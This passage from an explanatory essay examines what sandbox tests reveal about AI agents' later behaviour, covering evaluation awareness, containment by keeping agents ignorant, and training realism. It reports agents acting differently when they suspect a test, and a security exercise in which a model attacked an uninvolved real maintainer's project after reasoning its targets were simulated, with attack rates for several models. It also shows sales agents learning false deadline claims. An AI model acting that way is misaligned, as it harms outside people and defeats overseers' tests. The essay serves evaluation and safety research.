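The cases suggest that causal knowledge carries over better when an action's effect depends on software than when it depends on people. A test environment can use the same software as the real world but not the same customers and suppliers. Mona's record partly fits this pattern, since the agent handled online accounts and applications well but then struggled to run a café that people wanted to visit. The slow fixes also fit, because finding a flaw depends mostly on the program, while fixing it usually depends on a busy maintainer. The controlled studies fit as well, since their simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones.

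Mona forgot its own orders, and the agent at *Fortune* lost track of its purchases, so poor memory may explain as much of the agents' failure as unfamiliar people do. The speed of feedback may also matter. An agent can often check within minutes whether it has found a flaw in a program, but a café manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was good. If quick feedback explains the difference, agents should also do well with people when they can see the results quickly, as in a test of two advertisements, and badly with software whose faults take months to appear.

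## What a sandbox test tells developers about later behaviour

Developers who test an agent in a sandbox want to know how it will behave outside. If a discount raised sales in the simulator, the agent has to judge whether it will also raise them in a real shop. Its developers need to predict whether the agent will offer the discount there, even if that would be a mistake. They can record everything the agent does in the sandbox, but not what it would have done in situations that never came up.

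### Two models that fit the same behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers could predict about an agent's later behaviour under favourable conditions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and always picks the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded" in the test environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each action there. The observers see the actions and their results, but not the model.

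In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure, which is either good or poor, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see a patient's type. The table shows who recovers with A and with B, first when doctors leave blood pressure alone and then when a second drug keeps everyone's blood pressure good. The two models are possible versions of what the AI has learned.

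| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Left alone: A / B | Kept good, model 1: A / B | Kept good, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | Poor | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | Poor | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | Good | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | Poor | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

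Both models give the same results when doctors leave blood pressure alone, so an AI with either model chooses B throughout the test. Once patients take the second drug, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, but an AI with model 2 switches to A. More tests of the same kind can't show which model the AI has, because in those tests patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never have good blood pressure.

Even if doctors knew that model 1 was true of real patients, and so knew the right treatment, the AI might have learned model 2, which fits its experience equally well. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem shows how to recover an agent's model from its choices, but this requires its choices in many changed environments.

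### When observers can rule out a choice

Observers can rule out a choice by the agent if another choice would look better to it under every model that fits the test. To check this, they calculate the range of possible recovery rates for each treatment, much as the snack shop's owner did for the tourists. In the test, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. All of them recovered with B, and half of them recovered with A. The observers know nothing about how the other 60% would do with good blood pressure, so anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients could recover with B, and anywhere from 20% to 80% with A. The ranges overlap, so the observers can't rule out either treatment.

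If 90% of the patients in the test had good blood pressure, and those patients recovered at the same rates as before, B would cure 90% to 100% of all patients and A only 45% to 55%. The observers would then know that the AI won't choose A. At these recovery rates, they can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of the test patients have good blood pressure. Observers have fewer cases to guess about when a test more often produces the conditions that will hold later.

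Bellot and colleagues prove that this check rules out every choice the test can rule out, because for any choice that remains, some model fits the test and makes that choice the best one. Tests in several environments narrow the ranges. For example, if the agent will run a shop opposite a rival that always undercuts it, its developers can learn more by setting the rival's price low in some tests than by running extra weeks under ordinary conditions.

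Developers have to know what will change, though. If they tell the agent only that customers will be different, without saying how, its behaviour in the test rules out nothing. The same is true if the agent pursues a goal with no known relation to the reward that the developers measure. The CoinRun agent had a milder form of this problem, because reaching the end of the level and getting the coin always went together in training.

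Real agents are probably harder to predict than these results suggest. The agents that ran real shops forgot orders and brought back discounts they had just ended. An agent that always chose the best action according to its model would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

### When the agent takes the situation for a test

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks it is in a test. In a selection diagram, this puts an S-node on the agent's choices. That wouldn't affect an experiment on how discounts affect sales, but the developers want to predict the choices themselves, so for them the S-node is on the outcome, where it most undermines their predictions.

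If they could measure the agent's belief b about whether it is in a test, they could reweight their results:

P*(choice) = Σ_b P(choice | b) P*(b)

Suppose a shop agent sells below cost on 2% of days when it thinks the shop is a test and on 20% of days when it thinks the shop is real. If it suspects a test on 90% of days in the sandbox but only 10% in a real shop, the share of days with below-cost sales will rise from 3.8% to 18.2%. This calculation fails if something else affects both the belief and the choice. For example, an odd request from a customer might make the agent suspect a test and also make it more likely to cut the price.

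A sandbox test can overstate or understate how well a model will behave later. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

It is difficult to measure whether a model believes it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of any of the six models studied. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it or acting on it, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues that researchers should treat recognizing, mentioning and acting as separate. Telling a model that it is dealing with real users doesn't reliably convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative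 Misalignment* (2026), models that had been told this still classed the situation as a test with a probability of 15% to 55%.

Researchers have measured the effect on behaviour by changing what models are told:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. A note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model.
- *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used harmful requests. Calling the situation hypothetical made one model comply 30 percentage points more often. Calling it real lowered average compliance by about 5 or 6 points, and so did a warning that a grader would assess the reply. Only 21 of the 140 comparisons were statistically significant.
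- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to behave differently in tests. Telling it "this is not an evaluation" almost eliminated the test behaviour. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model.

"Real" and "graded" pushed compliance in the same direction, so a single scale from "test" to "real" can't describe what these models respond to. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) offers a partial explanation. When Qwen3-32B reasoned that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with risky requests 24 to 46 points more often than when it reasoned that someone was testing its limits. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted such thoughts into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed compliance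 in the expected direction. A developer who reduces a model's mentions of tests in general might therefore not reduce the kind that matters for safety.

Some studies find that test awareness has little or no effect on behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the internal signal of test awareness in two models, and neither showed more self-preservation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention a test. The effect seems to vary with the model and the behaviour, so developers can't apply a standard correction. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

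### A replay of a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran a security exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

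The model had written that the people it targeted were simulated. If this mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then made up to 16 edits stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. In other runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

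With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. So facts about the target changed the model's answers but didn't stop the attack, which a direct order usually did.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to complete the task shapes the conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the answer "simulated". The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less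 capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Anthropic found similarly biased reasoning in separate incidents involving its models.

The replay was a simulation, so a model that privately recognized this would have been right to think that nobody could get hurt. The researchers doubt that such recognition explains their main findings. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others they compared. Still, developers can't replace a test of an agent's conduct with an interview about it, because the interview is another environment and the agent may choose differently outside it.

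The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how often they would attack an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
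| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 was stopped mostly by obstacles, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a setting where attacks are easier.

The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the models differed in how often they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates may mean that they are safer, or only that they are better at spotting such tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. For GPT-6 Astra, awareness may instead have raised the attack rate, since it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still matter, because models sometimes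 mistake real work for a simulation too. The institute cites an OpenAI figure that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, and recommends that evaluators take misconduct seriously even when a model says that nothing is real.

### Stating what a test supports

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a standard form for claims based on sandbox tests. A claim should include the sandbox used, the assumptions, any interventions by the testers, the measurement method, the property the system showed, the scenarios in which it showed it, and the remaining uncertainty. It should then include the conclusion about real use that this evidence "supports, but does not by itself prove".

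Suppose a shop agent never sells below cost in five runs of *Vending-Bench 2*, and its developers want to conclude that it won't do so in a real office shop. In this form, the claim would read as follows:

The sales log from *Vending-Bench 2*, where customers are assumed not to argue about prices and nobody steps in, shows that the agent never sold below cost in five simulated years. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is still consistent with the agent selling below cost in as many as 45% of such years. It is evidence, but not proof, that the agent won't sell below cost in a real office shop.

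Singh and colleagues distinguish six kinds of assumption, and grade the evidence as strong, moderate, weak or absent. If nobody outside can tell how good the evidence is, they mark it unclear, which counts as absent. Reasonable grades for the shop agent might be:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Shop agent | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The sandbox contains the mechanisms that matter | A program stands in for customers | Weak |
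| Coverage | The tests include the situations that matter | No customers who haggle or forge documents | Absent |
| Observability | The testers can see what they need to | The log shows every price and cost | Strong |
| Containment | Mistakes can't do harm outside | No real money or goods | Strong |
| Transfer | There is reason to expect the same result outside | A few real shops, some of which sold below cost | Weak |
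| Governance | Others can check the test and its records | Depends on what the developers publish | Unclear |

For the actual grading, Singh and colleagues use fifteen narrower dimensions, such as timing and the realism of the network, but the same rule can be applied to these six. A claim is only as strong as its weakest relevant dimension:

E(D) = min e(d), over every dimension d that is relevant to D

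Here D is the claim about real use, e(d) is the grade for dimension d, and a dimension is relevant if a failure in it would be enough to defeat the claim. Neither a missing audit nor poor containment would make the agent sell below cost, so the developers can leave out those two dimensions. Coverage is relevant, because customers talked the agents in the real shops into selling at a loss. The test's support for the claim is therefore absent. The test does support a narrower claim, that the agent keeps its prices above cost when nobody asks it not to.

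A thousand more runs would reduce the uncertainty without improving any of the weak grades. If the developers added customers who haggle and forge documents, and the agent still held its prices, coverage might rise to moderate. The claim would then rise only from unsupported to weak, because fidelity and transfer would still limit it. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that high scores on simulated websites and tools do not support the claim that an agent can safely use someone's real accounts, because the tests leave out the consequences of mistakes in those accounts.

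The rule leaves the most important decision, which dimensions are relevant, to judgement. For cars and industrial equipment, Singh and colleagues base the choice on published safety standards. They know of no such standard for agents that use tools. Analysts therefore have to work from a list of what could go wrong, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge makes the result easier to dispute. Before the trials in real offices, a careful analyst might have overlooked forged board minutes and therefore given coverage a better grade.

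The grades are also a matter of opinion. Singh and colleagues assigned their own, without an independent panel. Earlier researchers on simulation credibility considered combining grades in this way but decided to report them separately. Reporting only the lowest grade helps prevent excessive claims, but it can't distinguish a sandbox with one weakness from one with five. Nor can a grade of "weak" be converted into a probability that the agent will misbehave.

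None of the fifteen dimensions covers whether the system recognizes the test. An analyst could count this under transfer, but would have to think of it first. Developers also need less evidence to conclude that an agent will sometimes attack an outsider than to conclude that it never will. One run in which it attacked is enough for the first claim, if they have a reason to think it wasn't attacking only because it believed the situation was simulated. The second claim requires tests that cover every situation in which it might attack.

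## Sandboxes as containment and as training grounds

Besides providing evidence about an agent, a sandbox can contain it in two ways. It can stop the agent from affecting the outside world, for example by giving it imitation tools, play money and no network connection. It can also keep the agent ignorant of the outside world, so that it couldn't carry out a harmful plan there even if it had the chance.

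Blocking an agent from affecting the real world works regardless of what the agent knows. No real customer loses money in *Vending-Bench*, even if its sales formula is wrong. But blocking can fail, as it did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and it ends when developers release the agent. The harm the agent can then do depends partly on whether its knowledge holds in the real world. Knowledge that holds makes the agent more useful, but it also weakens any protection that relied on the agent's ignorance.

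### The case for keeping agents ignorant

Jake Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes testing AI designs in a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. Developers would put agents of a given design in a simulated world with other agents, then measure how capable they become and how much they help others. Simboxes could range in complexity from a text adventure run by a language model to a detailed fantasy world. Agents would spend their whole lives in the simulation, and for the riskier designs, little more than an evaluation score would leave it.

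These worlds would have no computers, and their inhabitants would have no words for computation or simulation. Magic would replace technology, and agents would have practical reasons to work out its rules. Some spells could correspond to dangerous inventions such as nuclear weapons, so developers could see what an agent does with great power without teaching it about real weapons.

Cannell argues that what an agent can do depends on its knowledge as well as its intelligence. If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato. Even a very intelligent agent could therefore do little to a world it knew nothing about. Ignorance should also make the tests more informative, because an agent that thinks someone is judging it has a reason to behave well whatever its values. For this reason, Cannell would even keep religions that promise rewards after death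 for good deeds out of the sandbox. The studies of test awareness partly support this concern, although the effect varied between models.

In June 2026, ZZZZZZ, a user of the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, proposed training the most advanced models in a similar way. Under the proposal, *We Should Train Frontier AIs on a Synthetic World, Not Ours*, existing models would write a complete and consistent invented world, and developers would train new models on it instead of on human writing. A model doing real work would receive only the facts that the task required. ZZZZZZ argues that a model can't easily manipulate people if it has no accurate picture of them.

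A clever model might infer whatever its developers left out. A physicist who knew everything except relativity would keep finding measurements that the known theories couldn't explain. ZZZZZZ argues that this problem arises when a model is given a true picture of our world with one piece missing, whereas contradictions in an invented world don't point to the truth about ours. ZZZZZZ doesn't treat the model's ignorance as sufficient by itself, and also proposes monitoring its reasoning.

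### How ignorant a model can be

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, when the world was very different from today's. The researchers filtered out later material, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get past the filter in modern introductions to old books and in documents with the wrong date. The researchers also used modern Claude models to help train talkie to hold a conversation, and after this training a smaller version answered in the list format of modern websites.

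In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more care over this last step. When they trained their model to follow instructions, they restricted its responses to vocabulary from the historical documents.

An invented world would probably leak more information about the real one, because a model that knows the real world would write every page of it. ZZZZZZ accepts that a capable model might reconstruct reality from such traces and that the margin for preventing this is small.

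Training data that leaves out modern technology can still teach a model a lot about people. Books and newspapers from before 1931 contain plenty about flattery, fraud and salesmanship, so talkie's lack of information about computers doesn't show that it couldn't manipulate a customer.

### The case for realism

The less a sandbox resembles the real world, the less its training and test results apply there. In Suh and colleagues' study, an assistant trained with a basic simulated user did no better with real people than it had before training. Wu and Khatua report in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* that they spent about a month trying to train simulated users on synthetic data before deciding to collect data from real users instead.

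Talkie did worse on standard tests than a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. Much of the gap therefore came from facts Talkie lacked. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly transcribed scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

An unrealistic world also limits what a test can reveal. *Blog post review* (2022), a sympathetic review of the simbox proposal, identifies a trade-off between making the world realistic enough to judge an agent's values and keeping the agent contained. A simulated village might be enough to expose an agent that treats everyone badly, but not to show how an agent treats groups it doesn't belong to. An agent in a world with few resources may also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. Designers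 could add large societies and vast resources, but the simulation would cost more and the agent would learn more about a world like ours.

People use language models largely for their knowledge of the real world, so training every model on an invented world would mean giving up most current uses. Supplying facts as needed could recover some of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about hazardous biology from their models' training data and found that the models could still use such information when a prompt contained it. This suggests that the need-to-know scheme could work, but also that a model can learn from its prompts what was kept out of its training data. For example, an agent that answers customers' complaints has to read them, and will learn about customers from them.

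### Why the two aims conflict

The theory of transport suggests a conflict between making a sandbox realistic and keeping the system inside it ignorant, which spending more wouldn't remove. This conclusion comes from theory, not experiment.

If a simulator reproduces a mechanism faithfully, the selection diagram needs no S-node there. With z standing for everything else that directly affects the outcome y,

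P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z) for every action x

The equation covers harmful actions as well as helpful ones. Suppose the snack shop's agent can send each customer one of three messages about a box of snacks, and earns a reward for each sale. The table gives some invented figures for the share of customers who buy:

| Message | Faithful simulator | Simulated customers who ignore deadlines | Real shop |
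|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Honest answer to the customer's question | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| False claim that the price goes up tomorrow | 35% | 20% | 35% |

If simulated customers react to deadlines as real ones do, the agent learns to lie about deadlines, and the lie works in the real shop too. If simulated customers ignore deadlines, the agent learns to answer questions honestly, but it also learns that deadlines never matter, so it won't tell customers about a real upcoming price rise that they would want to know about. Customers who can't check a claim about a deadline react the same way whether it is true or false, so the designers can't accurately simulate the reaction to true claims without also simulating the reaction to false ones.

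Ignorance can prevent an unwanted plan only if the plan needs at least one mechanism that none of the wanted plans need. The designers can then deliberately model that mechanism incorrectly and keep the others accurate.

| Plan | Delivery times | Customers' response to deadlines | Rivals' response to offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder stock (wanted) | Needed | – | – |
| Announce a real deadline (wanted) | – | Needed | – |
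| Invent a deadline (unwanted) | – | Needed | – |
| Agree prices with a rival (unwanted) | – | – | Needed |

A simulator without realistic rivals wouldn't teach the agent how to fix prices with a rival, and both of the plans the designers want would still work. The designers can't use the same method to keep the simulator from teaching the agent to invent deadlines unless they give up announcing real ones. If they later want the agent to compete with other shops, they will have to add realistic rivals to the simulator and will lose the protection against price-fixing.

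Even when a plan needs a separate mechanism, an S-node on that mechanism isn't enough to prevent the plan. The agent's ignorance protects people only if the real mechanism differs from the simulated one enough to make the plan fail. An agent whose picture of customers is as rough as the one in Iyer's world model might still pick the most effective lie. Developers who train an agent in a simulator therefore need evidence that the simulator's mechanisms match the real ones, while developers who rely on the agent's ignorance need evidence that the mechanisms differ enough to make such plans fail.

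### Sales pitches that worked on real people

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran an experiment similar to the shop example. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's listings. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on each pair and chose a favourite. El and Zou trained Llama to write the pitches that most customers preferred and to predict their comments.

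On new products, the simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 55.9% of the time. Real people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in appeal was almost the same with them.

The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although the model had instructions to stay truthful. That is about three more pitches in every 1,000, which could easily be chance. The wider pattern is more convincing. El and Zou also tried a second model, a second training method, and simulated elections and social media, and harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, though these weren't independent.

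The increase in misleading pitches is too small to explain a gain of about six percentage points, so most of the added appeal must have come from something else. This suggests that developers could discourage false claims here without losing many sales. Doing so would change what the agent gains from lying but not what it knows about a lie's effect.

A more realistic simulator can help with this. The simulated customers judged the pitches but never received a product, so they never found out that a pitch was false. In the snack shop, suppose each sale earns $1 and a refund cancels that profit. Per 100 customers, the false deadline earns $35 before refunds and the honest answer earns $30. The lie earns less than the honest answer once more than one in seven of the misled buyers gets a refund. An agent could learn this from a simulator that included refunds, but it would still learn that lying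 raises same-day sales, and it could use that knowledge if someone later rewarded it for daily sales alone.

### Removing one kind of knowledge

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the closest experiment to choosing how faithfully a sandbox reproduces each mechanism. Rathi and Radford tried to make language models ignorant of medicine without making them worse at biology. They used a classifier to flag medical words and word fragments in the training text. In one version, the models could read the flagged text but weren't trained to predict it. In another, a blank marker replaced it.

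With the blank markers, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Filtering worked better on larger models.

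Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions. The models that lacked medical knowledge because of token filtering learned to refuse them better than the unfiltered model did.

Developers can therefore separate knowledge of two closely related fields when it consists of particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Manipulation is probably more like a tendency, because an agent that has learned what reassures worried customers already knows much of what it would need to exploit their worry.

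### What agents already know and what they learn later

A language model has already learned about real customers from its training text before it enters a sandbox. Giving the simulated customers strange reactions won't erase that knowledge, so an unrealistic shop makes the sandbox training less useful without making the model much more ignorant. Keeping an agent ignorant requires control over all of its training, which is why Cannell proposes raising agents inside the simulation and ZZZZZZ proposes replacing the training text.

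Training in a sandbox may improve a model's ability to learn even when it teaches the model no facts about the world. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models that trained first on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to their neighbours' states. The grids contain no facts about the world, but the models later learned language faster and predicted text better. Training first on the grids worked better than training first on ordinary web text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on data from simple algorithms improved later performance on language, computer code and informal mathematics, and that the benefits lasted through further training.

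Talkie learned a little programming in a similar way, although it had trained on text from before digital computers. After seeing examples in its prompt, it wrote some correct Python programs, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

These results suggest that a sandbox can build general skills without matching the real world, which is useful for training. But they also weaken the case for containment by ignorance, because an agent with such skills may not stay ignorant for long once it has real data. Suppose the snack shop's agent was trained in the simulator where customers ignore deadlines, and then tries a false deadline on real customers. With about 135 customers for each message, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise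 in the purchase rate from 20% to 35%. A busy shop might serve that many customers in a few days. The developers could prevent this by approving every message in advance, but they would then be relying on blocking rather than ignorance.

### Transferring the method instead of the agent

In Cannell's plan, developers would use simbox tests to find a good design and training method, then apply both to a new agent in the real world. The agents that grow up in simboxes aren't meant to be released, and nobody would need them to do real work, so they could stay ignorant. Developers make many exploratory training runs anyway, so Cannell thinks the tests could add as little as the equivalent of one more run.

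This avoids the conflict during testing. The final agent, however, learns from real data, so its ignorance can't protect anyone after release. The training method also has an effect that must carry over. Let d be the design and e the kind of world in which an agent grows up. The developers then want to know

P*(helpful | do(d)) = Σ_e P(helpful | do(d), e) P*(e)

Developers can use simboxes to estimate P(helpful | do(d), e) only for the kinds of world the simboxes include. Cannell would deliberately leave out computers and modern science, but the final agent will encounter both. This is the same problem as the missing tourists in the simulated shop. Even if a design produced helpful agents in all of 1,000 simboxes, its probability of doing so in a world with computers could be anything from 0 to 1 unless the developers made further assumptions.

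They would have to assume that the missing features make no difference to the values an agent acquires. Cannell argues that the exact physics doesn't matter much because intelligent agents learn to model whatever world they live in. That is plausible for differences in gravity or the look of the grass, but less so for differences that affect how an agent recognizes the beings it should help.

In Cannell's design, cues help locate the parts of the agent's world model that represent what others want, and the agent comes to care about those wants. A cue that picks out everyone in a fantasy village might miss a person the agent knows only through text messages, or pick out a cartoon character. CoinRun agents made a similar mistake when the coin's location changed.

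Using magic also assumes that a spell can stand for a weapon. By the standard that Rubenstein and colleagues set for coarse models, it can do so only if casting the spell has consequences that correspond to those of building the weapon. An agent might cast a destructive spell alone and in a moment, while a real weapon usually takes many people years to build, and some of them may object. An agent that won't cast the spell may still go along with a long weapons project in which no single step looks terrible.

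Developers could test some of these assumptions by adding the missing features one at a time. They might give some simboxes large societies and others simple calculating machines, then check whether the same design still produces helpful agents. The agents would also learn more about a world like ours from each addition, so the developers would have to rely more on blocking.

### Deciding what a sandbox is for

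Developers should state whether a sandbox is meant to contain an agent, to show how it behaves or to train it for real work, because each purpose needs different evidence. Singh and colleagues likewise treat a sandbox's fidelity as relative to a particular claim. It would also help if developers listed the mechanisms that the sandbox shares with the real world and the evidence that they match.

Some sandboxes, such as security exercises with copies of real software and accurate imitations of shopping sites, match the real world in the areas where an agent could do harm. The agent's developers shouldn't rely on its unfamiliarity with the real systems, and should block its access to those systems securely enough to stop an agent that already knows how they work.

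The list can go out of date when designers improve a simulator. If Andon Labs added realistic haggling customers to *Vending-Bench*, agents could practise turning down unreasonable requests and also learn which customers give in to pressure. Any developer who had relied on an agent's inexperience with people would then need to limit what the agent could say or sell to them.
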